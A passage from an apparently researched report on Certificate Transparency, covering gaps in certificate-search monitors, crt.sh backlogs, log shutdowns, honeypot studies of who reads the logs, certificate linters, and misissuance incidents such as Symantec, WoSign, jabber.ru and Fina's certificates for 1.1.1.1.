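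Ayer said Li and colleagues could not name a single certificate acceptable to browsers that was actually missing from SSLMate. They had written that SSLMate restricted searches for some domains to protect privacy. Ayer said the reason was instead that these searches take a lot of resources to run, and that customers can ask for access. Li and colleagues also wrote that SSLMate had promised to investigate and never reported back. Ayer disputed this and offered to publish the emails.

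Ayer concluded that there was no credible evidence of a serious problem. His objections make the SSLMate figure unreliable, but they have little bearing on the other services, because Google acknowledged its bug and Censys acknowledged its gap, and neither depends on how the researchers counted. Ayer sells a monitoring service, so he has a financial interest in the answer.

### Checking the monitors against each other

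Auditors check logs, but CT has nobody assigned to check monitors. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, a team that includes several of the earlier researchers, propose adding a "watcher" to do this. It works as follows:

1. The watcher regularly asks several services for all the certificates of a chosen set of domains.
2. It merges the answers into a reference set. It removes expired certificates and, unless they are new or very short-lived, those that only one or two services returned.
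3. It compares each service's answer with the reference set and sets aside the gaps that the service's usual delay, its limit on results or its choice of logs can explain.
4. A fuller version of the watcher then trains a classifier on 778 features of the certificates, such as lifetime and number of names, to find out what the remaining missing ones have in common. A person turns the strongest features into a guess about the fault and tests it.
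5. To locate the fault, the person searches for a missing certificate by its fingerprint, and then by its exact domain name. If the fingerprint fails, the service probably never stored the certificate. If only the exact name fails, it probably indexed the certificate wrongly.

Anyone can run the simple version, which covers the first three steps. Checking a domain took 163 seconds and used about 1.2 megabytes of downloaded data.

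From January 25 to March 16, 2020, Sun and colleagues tested the same five services, and a search page run by the CA Entrust, on 3,996 websites. Together the services returned 964,050 different certificates.

| Service | Missing at some point in the trial | Missing throughout | Days until nearly all its late certificates appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% | 6 |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% | 2 |
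| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% | 15 |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% | 2 |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% | 34 |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% | 4 |

The first column of percentages is a strict measure, because it counts a certificate as missing if a service was a day late with it. SSLMate's 32.2% comes mostly from two days in February when a search ended in an error message, once for ondemand.com and once for cisco.com. An owner who gets an error message knows to try again, but a list with certificates missing looks complete. The percentages for certificates missing throughout are therefore more worrying, and SSLMate did as well as crt.sh on that measure, which supports Ayer's defence of his service.

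The rule in step 2 can hide real misses, because if four of the six services miss a genuine certificate, the watcher discards it as irrelevant and counts no miss against any of them. This did no harm in the trial, where the rule removed only 94 records. Facebook had misread the dates on 42 of them, and the other 52 were email certificates.

Sun and colleagues counted 14 flaws in the design or workings of the services. The one that affected the most certificates was in Facebook's search, which split long results into pages and lost or repeated entries between them. This caused nearly 593,000 certificates to be missing. Facebook fixed the flaw in September 2020, but then capped results at 10,000 and returned the oldest first, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired certificates. Entrust capped results at 5,000, which explained most of its gaps, and read only Google's logs. Google's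 search was bad at returning certificates with a lifetime under 91 days, which made up 98% of those it missed.

### How a parsing fault hides a certificate

A search service reads each certificate when it arrives and copies the domain names into an index. When someone types in a domain name, the service searches only that index.

If a certificate contains something the service's program can't handle, such as an unexpected character or an extremely long list of names, the program may store the certificate without indexing any names. Searches for the owner's domain then miss the certificate without giving an error. Anyone who has its fingerprint can still find it, but computing the fingerprint requires the certificate the owner is trying to find. A browser, which uses different software, may still read the certificate and accept it.

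In the trial, Censys marked 2,895 of the 3,178 certificates with very long lists of names as unparsable, and its website showed only their fingerprints. Entrust's index was case-sensitive, although domain names are not, and it returned none of the 1,428 certificates that mixed capital and small letters.

Few certificates trigger such faults, but their low number understates the danger. The fault occurs every time its conditions are met, so a forger who learned of it could design a certificate to trigger it. Delays are harder to exploit because they end.

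A service can also fail to look in the right field. Some certificates name an internet address instead of a domain, and in 2018 the searches by Facebook, Google and SSLMate compared only domain names. (Cloudflare's own monitoring later failed to alert it to unauthorised certificates for its address 1.1.1.1, twelve of which Ristić reports.)

After Sun and colleagues reported bugs to the services, Censys confirmed that it had labelled some valid certificates as expired, but didn't respond to the other reports. Entrust didn't answer. The researchers sent SSLMate no report because they had found no bugs in it. Google fixed an error with precertificates, but said that its search was not a monitor as the CT standard defines one and that people shouldn't use it for deep security analysis. Li and colleagues record that Google's own page had invited site owners to use the search to check for wrongly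 issued certificates for their domains.

### Which of the old figures still apply

The 52.3% figure for Google no longer applies to any running service. Google fixed the main bug in 2019, and by 2024 Sun and colleagues listed its search as suspended, so their own 9.9% figure for Google is also obsolete.

The remaining 2018 figures are for services that have since changed. Sectigo gave crt.sh a new database layout and index in 2019, so the 14.4% refers to an older system. Censys was still repairing its gap when Li and colleagues measured 12.6%. Facebook's figures of 34.0% and 65.7% predate its paging fix. SSLMate's 47.1% was doubtful from the start, and the 2020 trial contradicts it. None of these numbers is a good reason to choose or avoid a service today, though similar faults could occur in any service that indexes certificates.

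Some smaller services have also shut down. CT-Observatory stopped in September 2018, and Graham Edgecombe's monitor, which checked whether logs were working correctly, no longer runs.

Sun and colleagues recommended that every service publish its usual delay, its limit on results and the logs it reads. They suggested a maximum delay of four days, because CAs can issue certificates that last only that long. If a service takes longer, such a certificate expires before the service lists it, so anyone who searches only for unexpired certificates will never see it.

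SSLMate now publishes its backlog for each log. It says its coverage ensures that it will detect any certificate that Apple's or Chrome's software accepts. If a customer's contract includes that promise, it is the kind of commitment Palmer had in mind.

### The condition of crt.sh

crt.sh also publishes its backlogs, and they have often been long. It is free, and people who report misissued certificates regularly link to it, so its delays affect many people besides domain owners.

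Sectigo's *Performance improvements* (2023) described a backlog at crt.sh that had grown over several months and announced changes to speed up processing. In December 2023, a database fault stopped crt.sh from reading logs for two weeks, and the service was about 357 million entries behind when it restarted, according to *Data loss/corruption, but database recovery in progress*. Another backlog began in October 2024 and lasted until spring 2025, by which time Sectigo had moved the service to faster storage (*Backlog on monitored logs ?*).

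The logs caused some of the delay by limiting how fast any one address can download entries. In April 2025 Rob Stradling of Sectigo reported in *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* that these limits had left crt.sh about 90 million entries behind on one DigiCert log. SSLMate had no backlog for that log, so keeping up was possible, and Stradling asked the mailing list for advice.

In July 2025 crt.sh's operator wrote on its user forum that demand from both the logs and people's searches kept increasing. Users reported errors and failed connections in March and April 2026, and from about April 30 new certificates stopped showing up. In *Crt.sh not updating*, a discussion on Let's Encrypt's forum, users put the delay at about three weeks. One found it a little scary that such an important resource could stop like this, and others recommended Censys or a smaller free search. By the end of the discussion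 crt.sh had mostly caught up.

An owner who relied on crt.sh alone had no monitoring for those three weeks. By comparison, the DigiNotar certificates went undiscovered for seven weeks.

On May 28, 2026, Sectigo's *Revamping crt.sh* announced a rebuild of the service's database. The copies that answer searches were freezing almost daily, and Sectigo didn't know why. The engineer in charge mainly blamed the index introduced in 2019, which had saved space but couldn't sort results efficiently. Sectigo plans to copy everything into a new database with a separate table of names, similar to the original 2015 design. The engineer gave no completion date and warned that disk space would be tight. The change will also break many queries written for the old database.

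### When a log closes

A monitor can report only the entries it read before a log disappeared. Operators divide their logs by certificate expiry date so that they can close each part once its certificates have expired, but some parts fail earlier. In April 2025 DigiCert found that entries were missing from one of its 2025 logs, whose database had been overloaded, and recommended that browsers retire it (*DigiCert working to address log issues*). *Log failures*, a set of slides from 2025, counts 23 log failures and classes 16 as fatal. In six cases a log had issued an SCT for a certificate but never added the certificate, so no monitor could have found it there.

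Planned closures can also cause trouble. In January 2026 Filippo Valsorda of Geomys shut down Tuscolo2025h2, a log for certificates expiring in the second half of 2025 (*Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*). Ayer pointed out that Chrome still listed the log as usable and doesn't check whether a certificate's expiry date falls within the log's range. So Chrome would still have accepted an SCT from a log that nobody could read.

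No certificate was lost, because the log's final tree held none that were still valid. But a new monitor could confirm that only by downloading the archive. The archive exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes and was available only through a file-sharing network. Existing monitors that try to read every recognised log would raise an alarm, and Ayer worried that false alarms would teach people to ignore real ones. He said that this was not the first log to close too early, and that poor coordination could eventually leave monitors unable to reach certificates that browsers still trust.

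Valsorda thought that taking a log offline was much the same as closing it to new entries, since existing monitors could together confirm what it contained. But he made it readable again the same day. IPng Networks paused the closure of two of its own logs.

Joe DeBlasio apologised for Chrome's poor communication and said that its policy doesn't allow operators to shut down a log that Chrome still lists as usable. Chrome had been changing the status of logs by hand and in batches, so the changes came weeks after a log's last certificates had expired. He was reviewing code that would reject a log automatically a week after the log's period ended, and he wanted monitors to have time to finish reading a log before it went offline.

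A week may not be enough for everyone. Kurt Roeckx wrote in the same discussion that he was still working through some of the 2025 logs and would probably stop, because he no longer had the resources to keep up. Valsorda asked him which resources he was short of.

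## Who reads the certificate logs, and why

Keeping up with the logs takes enough resources that nobody does it without a reason. A log's operator can see which machines download its entries but not what their owners do with the entries, so researchers have set traps called honeypots. They obtain a certificate for a website name that nobody could guess, publish the name nowhere but in the logs, and record who looks for the site. Anyone who does almost certainly got the name from the logs, directly or through somebody else who reads them.

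### What the honeypots caught

*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle et al., 2018) reports an early test of who reads certificate logs. In April 2018 the researchers got certificates for 11 domain names, each containing 12 random characters, and recorded the traffic until mid-May. The first request for each name's internet address came 73 to 197 seconds after its certificate reached a log. Requests about all 11 names came from the networks of Google, Amazon and two hosting companies, and requests about nine came from Deteque, a division of the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus.

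A request from Google's network doesn't prove that Google was reading the logs, because anyone can use Google's public address-lookup service. Some of those requests carried data that traced them to 12 other networks. A machine linked to one of those networks later tried to connect to 30 ports, the numbered openings through which a computer offers its services. The machine's hosting provider was known for ignoring abuse complaints.

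Any computer on the internet gets random visits, and this study had no unlogged sites for comparison. *Certifiably Vulnerable* (Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) added them. In 2021, the researchers ran honeypots for 200 days, pairing each site that had a logged certificate with a twin that had a self-signed, unlogged one. On IPv4, the older kind of internet address, a scanner can try every address, so the twin had visitors too. It received web requests from 34 addresses, while the logged site received them from 90. IPv6, the newer kind, has far too many addresses to try them all. There the logged site received about 2,700 packets and the twin received none.

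Visitors also arrived sooner than in 2018. The first lookup came after 23 seconds and the first web request after 84 seconds, whereas Scheitle and colleagues had waited at least 59 minutes for a web request. Lookups surged again whenever the certificate was renewed. Pletinckx and colleagues still considered the extra traffic mild.

In *Uninvited Guests*, Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis (2022) tried to find out what the visitors wanted. From November 2021 to January 2022, their 12 servers obtained 4,657 certificates. Some of the domain names contained a brand that criminals often imitate, as in "paypal-reviews". Others suggested software that attackers might target, such as "wp-admin", the control panel of a WordPress site. The rest were a baseline, made from the names of fruits, vegetables and colours.

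The sites drew 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 addresses. On average the first request came 5.9 minutes after the certificate, and the fastest took 12 seconds. Most of the addresses visited only the names with brands in them. Almost 80% of the visitors to those names sent one request and never returned, compared with about 30% for the other names. Kondracki and colleagues think the one-time visitors were mostly anti-phishing services checking whether a new page imitated the brand. Over three quarters of visitors claimed to be ordinary browsers, but the technical traces of their connections matched a browser in only 2% to 12% of cases, depending on the kind of name.

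Little of the traffic came from attackers. Some 675 addresses tried to log in to decoy services for remote access or file transfer, and 272 sent web requests that matched known attacks or probes. The researchers also grouped visitors by the exact set of pages they requested, since copies of the same program request the same pages. Of the 539 groups, 105 had made at least one malicious request.

The Log4j flaw, a hole in widely used Java software, became public during the study. Attempts to exploit it came from 181 addresses that contacted the servers directly by IP address. Only three addresses tried it on the logged names, and two of those belonged to anti-abuse organisations. So attackers using the new flaw mostly scanned the whole internet rather than using the logs. However, the servers answered every request with a page explaining the experiment, so an attacker looking for a real WordPress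 site had little reason to stay.

Two newer studies cover IPv6, where scanners most need a list of names. Bin Tanveer, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, obtained certificates for sites in a block of addresses that scanners had already found. Traffic rose about tenfold, but the number of networks sending it barely changed, so the scanners already there were sending more. Kappes, Steger and colleagues (2026), in *How Did You Find That Address?*, answered every lookup with a different address, so they could match each scan to the lookup behind it. Their honeypot ran from April to October 2025 and advertised names through the logs, lists of registered domains and a ranking of popular sites. Over half of the networks that came through the logs always scanned within a minute of looking up the name.

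Kappes and colleagues also identified some of the visitors. Driftnet, a British security company, sent 7.1 million of the 9.4 million packets, though it used the domain lists as well as the logs. Censys, which runs one of the certificate searches, returned almost exactly a week after each lookup.

### What a list of new websites is good for

All these visitors use the logs as a running list of new websites, though CT's designers never set out to provide one. Attackers want to reach a badly configured site before its administrator has finished setting it up, according to a diary entry on DShield, a site where security analysts report what they see.

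Whether new sites are easier targets is less clear. Pletinckx and colleagues concluded that they aren't, although in their first check only 15.3% of new sites were free of the known flaws they looked for, against 23.8% of sites that had just renewed a certificate. Their result for neglected sites was clearer. Because certificates expire, someone with a copy of an old log can find names whose owners stopped renewing and check which sites are still running. Of about 1.2 billion names the researchers probed, 11 million served an expired certificate, and those sites tended to run older software with more known flaws.

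Phishing hunters search the logs for domain names that imitate a company's. Criminals who set up a fake login page need a certificate for it, and they can get one legitimately because they own the misleading name. Scheitle and colleagues searched the logs with simple text patterns and found 63,000 names containing "appleid" that didn't belong to Apple. Including names that imitated PayPal, Microsoft, Google and eBay, they found over 126,000 suspicious names. Facebook and SSLMate already sold or gave away alerts for such names, but neither had published how well the alerts worked.

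Academic researchers use the same list to study the web. *DarkDNS* (2024) finds domains that criminals or others register and abandon within hours, by looking for names that are in the logs but missing from the latest daily lists of registered domains. Companies that train AI models may be readers too. Feedbagel's *OpenAI Appears to Scrape Certificate Transparency Logs for New Websites to Crawl* relays a site owner's server record, which shows a request from what looked like OpenAI's crawler almost as soon as the owner had a new certificate. That is one incident, and whoever sent the request could have faked the crawler's name.

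### Domain owners

Domain owners, the people CT was meant to protect, are harder to count. No survey seems to have measured what share of them watch the logs. Honeypots can't detect those who do, because an owner who gets an alert about their own domain has no reason to visit a stranger's. The best evidence is a few public tickets in which organisations discuss whether and how to start monitoring. These organisations are technically skilled and work in the open, so the tickets probably overstate how much domain owners in general watch the logs.

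In about 2016, a Mozilla engineer who signs as jvehent proposed watching the logs for certificates issued for Mozilla's domains, in *Monitor the Certificate Transparency log for unexpected issuance of certificates*. A colleague soon had SSLMate's free program checking five domains every hour. Then jvehent asked what they would do with the results. Staff at hundreds of Mozilla sites obtained their own certificates, so there would be several alerts a week, and nobody could tell from an alert whether a colleague had requested the certificate. Another colleague expected a few thousand certificates every 90 days once the sites moved to Let's Encrypt.

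The engineers considered requiring staff to register each certificate in advance, but one of them objected that free automatic certificates were supposed to remove that sort of hurdle. They also discussed watching only the most important sites, and ignoring certificates from DigiCert, which had issued 207 of the 214 trusted certificates they found.

In the end they sent the entries to Mozilla's security database without a rule to raise an alarm if somebody obtained a Let's Encrypt certificate for www.mozilla.org. They accepted this because Let's Encrypt was blocking certificates for Mozilla's names, and they wanted some monitoring in place before asking it to lift the block. About three years later the assigned engineer closed the ticket because the data had been arriving for some time. The ticket doesn't record whether anyone ever added the alarm.

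The Tor Project's ticket *monitor certificate transparency logs* describes the same difficulty. Tor, which makes software for anonymous browsing, wants an alert when a rogue certificate appears, and the ticket calls this "a surprisingly hard problem". It is hard because the logs are large and Tor's own renewals mustn't set off the alert. Debian, the Linux distribution, avoids such false alarms by comparing each logged certificate with its own stored copies and keeping a list of exceptions. That works for an organisation that knows where all its certificates are, but Mozilla didn't know where all of its were.

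A domain owner who subscribes to a monitoring service doesn't have to download the logs, but still has to sort through the certificates the service finds. Andrew Ayer of SSLMate wrote in *Making Certificates Easier and Helping the Ecosystem* (2018) that he published the core of his monitor as free software so that non-profits could watch the logs without depending on a commercial service. He added that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, was using it.

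### Software that checks the rules

Other readers go through everybody's certificates and don't need to know who owns the domains. They can use a program called a linter, which tests certificates against the Baseline Requirements, a rulebook agreed on by CAs and browser makers. The linter has a small test for each rule. For example, the rulebook requires every certificate to use version 3 of the standard format. The test first checks whether the rule applies to the certificate (this one always does), then reads the version number and reports an error if it isn't 3. Linters report an error when a certificate breaks a "must" and a warning when it ignores a "should". A certificate with an error counts as misissued even if the domain's owner asked for it.

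Kumar, Wang and colleagues built a linter with 224 tests for *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018) and ran it on 240 million certificates from the logs and from internet scans. The job took six hours on five servers. The share of trusted certificates with errors fell from 12.4% of those issued in 2012 to 0.02% of those issued in 2017.

Part of the fall comes from Let's Encrypt, which by then had issued 61% of all valid certificates and made almost no mistakes. Excluding Let's Encrypt, the 2017 rate is 0.2%. But the number of faulty certificates also fell, from about 287,000 in 2012 to about 23,000 in the first seven months of 2017, while the total number of certificates grew more than fortyfold. The worst rates were at small CAs. All 39 of PROCERT's valid certificates broke the rules, and in September 2017 Mozilla announced a plan to remove PROCERT.

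Before that, finding such errors was mostly up to volunteers on a Mozilla mailing list. Kumar and colleagues reviewed 6,069 of its posts and found that people often came across bad certificates by chance and that the discussion was skewed towards large CAs. A linter applies the same checks to a CA with 39 certificates as to one with 36 million. Censys and crt.sh both adopted this linter, so anyone looking up a certificate could see its errors.

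### Sixteen CAs with the same problem

In December 2025 a log reader found a fault that the rules don't cover, which Ayer describes in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) on agwa.name. Operators divide their logs by certificate expiry date, so CAs have to move to new logs about twice a year. From late November, CAs could issue certificates expiring in 2027, and they needed logs that both Apple and Chrome accepted for that period. Two of Google's new logs were late because someone had set Chrome's waiting period to 70 days instead of 30, and two of DigiCert's were missing from Apple's list. Many other logs were ready, and Apple and Google both publish lists that a CA's software can read.

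It started with a post by Arabella Barks on Mozilla's list about a single certificate from the CA Certum. Ayer suspected there were more and searched his company's copy of the logs:

1. He pulled out every precertificate in the four problem logs.
2. For each one he looked for the finished certificate, since the CA might have included enough SCTs from other logs.
3. If he found it, he ran it through a program that applies the browsers' rules.
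4. If he didn't, he counted the other logs that held the precertificate. With fewer than three usable ones, the finished certificate could not have had enough SCTs.

He found 16 CAs issuing certificates that some or all of the main browsers reject. A week after he first published his findings, five had fixed their systems. The other 11 had all issued more broken certificates within the previous two days. His monitor caught a separate error at Cybertrust Japan, which was blanking out a field that the newer static logs fill in. The log's signature covers that field, so blanking it made the SCT invalid.

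None of these certificates put a visitor at risk, because the browsers refused them. They did hurt the site owners whose customers saw a security warning.

Ayer had caught a similar fault that May. As he tells it in *GoDaddy Issues Thousands of Certificates That Don't Work in Safari (again)*, DigiCert had told Apple and Google that two of its logs took certificates expiring up to July 1, 2026, when the real limit was July 7. Nobody noticed for almost a year, until GoDaddy started logging precertificates that expired in those six days. Ayer's monitor, which checks that each certificate expires within its log's published period, raised a warning just after midnight on May 30. He reported the fault that morning and DigiCert corrected the logs by 22:04, but GoDaddy had already logged 5,079 of the precertificates.

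Ayer sells a service that warns customers about certificates that will fail, and his post about GoDaddy ends by advertising it. His customers pay him to read the logs, which also benefits the rest of the web.

### What CAs report about themselves

When a CA breaks a browser maker's rules, it has to publish an incident report and answer questions from the public. Failing to include enough SCTs didn't break those rules, so Ayer expected never to learn what had gone wrong at the 16. Explanations did appear for at least two. Microsec filed a report titled "CT Logging mistakes" on December 14, and five days later SECOM reported the blanked-out field at Cybertrust Japan.

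Both appear in a list that Ben Wilson (2026), who manages Mozilla's CA programme, posted to the mailing list of the CCADB, a public database of CAs. With the help of AI he reviewed 141 incident reports, 76 of them still open, and found that many CAs had published wrong or outdated information about themselves, such as web addresses that didn't match the ones in their certificates. Others had written a rule into their documents but never into the software that issues certificates. In several cases a CA ran a linter that had no test for the rule the CA broke. Careless staff and weak cryptography caused few of the incidents.

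Only 15 of the 76 open reports are labelled as being about misissued certificates of any kind. Another 20 record findings by auditors, 14 of them at one CA, SwissSign, and eight are about CAs that had left their contact details out of the database. A CA that files many reports may be more diligent than others, so these numbers are a poor measure of who is trustworthy. The review may also miss break-ins and stolen keys. When a list member, Suchan Seo, asked whether it included a separate category for security vulnerabilities, which outsiders may not be able to see, Wilson replied that he had used only the compliance reports.

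### What each reader would overlook

Readers look for different things, and most of them discard the rest:

| Reader | What they gain | What they would notice | What they would probably pass over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain owner with alerts | Protection for their own name | A certificate nobody on their side requested, if they keep track | Anything in other people's names |
| Monitoring company | Subscriptions and reputation | Unusable certificates, misbehaving logs | A well-formed forgery in a non-customer's name |
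| Volunteer or academic with a linter | Publications, a safer web | Broken rules at any CA | A forgery that follows the rules |
| Browser maker | CAs and logs its users can rely on | Faulty logs, CAs that break its rules | A forgery nobody has reported |
| Phishing hunter | Protection for a brand | Names that imitate the brand | A forgery in the brand's real name |
| Web crawler or scanner | New sites to index or study | New names | Whether the owner requested the certificate |
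| Attacker | New targets | New or neglected sites | Whether the owner requested the certificate |

The last column is an inference from how these readers filter the logs. Scheitle and colleagues, for example, removed every name under apple.com from their phishing search because those names are Apple's own. That filter would also have removed a forged certificate for Apple's real login page. *DarkDNS* keeps only names that the domain lists don't yet include, so it would drop a forgery for an established site at the first step. Owners can miss forgeries in the same way. If Mozilla had ignored DigiCert's certificates, as its engineers discussed, it would have missed any that an intruder tricked DigiCert into issuing for a Mozilla site.

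## How misissued certificates were found, and how some were missed

Logs expose a misissued certificate only if someone reading them looks in the right place. A few well-documented incidents show who was looking, how long detection took, and what happened to the CA afterwards.

### Symantec and Certinomis

In September 2015 a Google monitor found a logged certificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, had issued it during an internal test. The certificate was valid for one day, and Google published the case within days. EFF, an American digital-rights group, called it the first reported misissued certificate found through CT.

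The discovery was partly luck. At the time, Chrome required logging only for extended-validation certificates, for which a CA checks the customer's legal identity as well as control of the domain, and Symantec's staff happened to be testing one of those. If they had issued an ordinary certificate for google.com without logging it, browsers would still have accepted it.

EFF at first thought Symantec's misissuance was far smaller in scale than earlier breaches. But SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* reports that over several years Symantec issued more than 100 test certificates for 76 domains without the owners' permission. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its certificates. Ayer's 2016 post *What Will Happen to WoSign?* explains that Chrome 53 rejected any Symantec certificate dated June 1, 2016 or later that wasn't in the logs.

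In 2017 Ayer tried the example search on the home page of Cert Spotter, SSLMate's monitoring service. It led him to more than 100 certificates that Symantec had issued without proper checks, some of them for example.com, a domain reserved for use in documentation. The logging rule from the first case may be why some of these were in the logs, though that is a guess. An investigation then uncovered more misconduct, and every major platform stopped trusting Symantec. Serrano, Hadan and Camp add in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)* that Symantec had to sell its certificate business to DigiCert because of chronic bad practices at the CAs it owned.

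Certinomis, a French CA, lost Mozilla's trust in the same way. In 2018 Ayer learned from a Cert Spotter alert that Certinomis had issued an unauthorised certificate for test.com. He then searched the logs and found others, including one for pourtest.com ("pour test" is French for "for testing").

SSLMate's account needs checking because the company sells monitoring and its timeline credits its founder, Ayer, with the discovery in four of 20 entries. EFF confirms the 2015 discovery, and Serrano and colleagues confirm the outcome for Symantec, but the Certinomis account comes only from SSLMate. At least one entry is oversimplified. SSLMate writes that browsers distrusted CNNIC, a Chinese CA, in 2015, but Ayer explained in a 2016 post that Google and Mozilla rejected only new CNNIC certificates and continued to trust existing ones.

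Thirteen of the timeline's entries date from after the first log opened in 2013, and it credits the logs with only three of those discoveries, the two Symantec cases and Certinomis. Seven others came from outsiders who tested a CA's procedures or stumbled on a flaw in them. One CA, GoDaddy, found its own problem in a self-audit. The timeline doesn't explain how the remaining two were discovered.

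### WoSign and the problem of false dates

Outsiders caught WoSign, another Chinese CA, without the logs. In 2015 a researcher discovered that it accepted proof of domain control from network ports that any ordinary user of a shared machine can open, and used this flaw to get a certificate for a university. Then Stephen Schrauger, who administered only med.ucf.edu, accidentally received a certificate for www.ucf.edu. To test the flaw, he got two more for GitHub, the software-hosting site.

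WoSign learned of the GitHub certificates but failed to find the one for www.ucf.edu. It didn't tell any browser maker about either flaw, and its annual audit didn't mention them. The public found out about the flaws a year later.

Browser makers then had to choose a penalty, and Ayer's post reviews those they had used before. They had removed DigiNotar altogether. They had restricted ANSSI, a French government CA that had let someone intercept encrypted traffic, to names ending in .fr and the domains of French territories. Chrome and Firefox had carried a list of all of CNNIC's existing certificates, which worked because there were only a couple of thousand. WoSign had customers around the world and over 100,000 unexpired certificates, so a regional limit made no sense and a list would have been too long. Removing WoSign outright would have broken all the sites using its certificates at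 once and taught their visitors to click through warnings.

That left compulsory logging, the penalty Symantec had received. WoSign had itself promised to log everything it issued after July 5, 2016, and had asked browsers to reject later certificates that it hadn't logged. But a browser relies on the issue date that the CA writes in the certificate, and WoSign had already been caught backdating certificates. It could have kept issuing unlogged ones by backdating them. All major platforms eventually stopped trusting it.

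Chrome can now get round this by basing its cut-off on the time in an SCT, which the log writes, not the CA. A July 2026 incident record at Mozilla Bugzilla (2026), the public tracker where CAs file their reports, gives an example. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, had accepted Chrome's phase-out of one of its hierarchies rather than ask for an exemption, and Chrome's cut-off was an SCT dated September 30, 2026. To get a backdated certificate past that rule, a CA would need the help of dishonest logs.

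### jabber.ru

People reading the logs found the misissued certificates in the Symantec and Certinomis cases. But in October 2023 the operator of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, reported that an attacker had been intercepting its users' encrypted connections, possibly for up to six months, with certificates that were in the logs the whole time.

The attacker intercepted all traffic to the service's machines at two hosting companies, Hetzner in Germany and Linode. This was enough to get a certificate, because the attacker could answer the CA's check of domain control in the server's place, and the CA had no way to notice.

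The attack came to light because the attacker carelessly let one of the certificates expire. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, an essay by the engineer who designed one of the countermeasures, calls the attacker slapdash and warns that others will do better. Its author thinks a government was probably responsible, most likely Germany's, but has no proof.

The operators could have caught the attack early by watching the logs for certificates they hadn't requested. According to the essay, this wasn't easy for a small service. Cert Spotter, the main monitoring product, probably cost more than volunteers could pay, although anyone could run the free version. The existing tools also weren't good at telling an owner's renewals from a stranger's certificate.

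The operators could also have connected to their own service regularly and checked which key it presented. An attacker can evade this check by not intercepting the test connections, or by intercepting only the people it is targeting.

The logs might not have helped against a better attacker either. Chrome's 2026 logging rule for CAs was not yet in force, so a customer could still ask for an unlogged certificate. Most programs other than browsers never check for SCTs, probably including most apps for the protocol jabber.ru uses. So this attacker could have used an unlogged certificate, but used a logged one.

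The author's countermeasure acts before a certificate is issued. The owner of a domain publishes a record naming the one customer account, at one CA, that may obtain certificates for it. Other CAs should then refuse to issue one, and the named CA should refuse requests from any other account. An interceptor could forge this record too, so the owner must also sign the domain's address records cryptographically.

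### Fina and 1.1.1.1

The best-documented failure is more recent. It involves a company that runs both a log and a monitoring service for its customers.

Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into internet addresses, and millions of devices depend on it. Someone who impersonated the service could see which sites people look up and send them elsewhere. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian financial agency that also runs a CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said its staff had entered the address by mistake while testing their production system.

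Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists when Fina issued and revoked each certificate. Fina revoked five within 33 minutes and four more after about 19 to 42 days. The other three, from May, July and August 2025, were still valid when the public learned of the misissuance. So people at Fina had revoked nine of the certificates without Cloudflare hearing about it.

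The first public notice was a post on the forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025, 561 days after the first certificate. The rest went like this (times in UTC):

1. On September 2 at 04:50, someone reported the certificates through the programme Cloudflare runs for outside security researchers. Cloudflare's staff sorted the report wrongly and didn't act on it.
2. On September 3 at 02:35 a second report arrived the same way, and they mishandled that too.
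3. At 10:59 that day Cloudflare's engineers saw a message on a public mailing list about CT. They replied at 11:33 and declared an incident at 12:08.
4. At 12:16 Cloudflare notified Fina, Microsoft and the EU body concerned.
5. By 21:27 Microsoft was blocking the certificates that Cloudflare had identified.
6. Between 06:13 and 06:34 on September 4, Fina revoked the last of them.

The forum post came 18 months after the first certificate, and almost 55 more hours passed before an incident was declared. Once the right people knew, Microsoft's users had protection in about ten hours.

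Cloudflare admitted to three failures of its own. Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for numeric addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Its alerts also lacked good filters, and the company manages too many names for its staff to review the entries by hand. Because the alerts were noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all of its domains. Mozilla's engineers had foreseen much the same problems for their own sites almost ten years earlier.

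Cloudflare also called the detection lucky. Fina had logged the certificates, but most programs that use 1.1.1.1 over an encrypted connection don't require an SCT, so they would have accepted unlogged certificates too. Cloudflare checked the logs for other unauthorised certificates in its name and found none, but this check could find only logged certificates.

The danger depended on who trusted Fina. Its root was on Microsoft's list and an EU list, but Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome didn't accept it by default. An attacker would have needed a certificate's private key and a way to intercept traffic from a device that trusted Fina. Fina says the keys never left its premises and that its staff destroyed them, but nobody outside Fina can verify this. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the internet's routing system to divert traffic meant for 1.1.1.1, but it couldn't rule out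 interception close to a user, which it had no way of seeing.

The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) counted about 201 unexpired certificates from Fina, a tiny share of the web's total. It blames Microsoft for accepting so many small CAs without watching the logs for their mistakes. It also points out that attackers can read the logs to find CAs with a record of errors and go to the weakest one.

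### What became of Fina

The discussion took place on a Mozilla mailing list, where *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) had listed the three certificates that were still valid. Ben Wilson of Mozilla replied that Fina had never been part of Mozilla's root program, so the people best at questioning a CA had no power over Fina. Fina filed a report on Mozilla's tracker anyway, on September 4.

The report understated the problem. Christopher Kunz noticed a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an Oracle address, which brought the total to 13. A list member called Wayne searched Censys and quickly found other certificates with different kinds of faults, such as private network addresses, names without an ending like .hr, and names containing spaces. On September 19 Zhang pointed out that Fina still hadn't revoked these.

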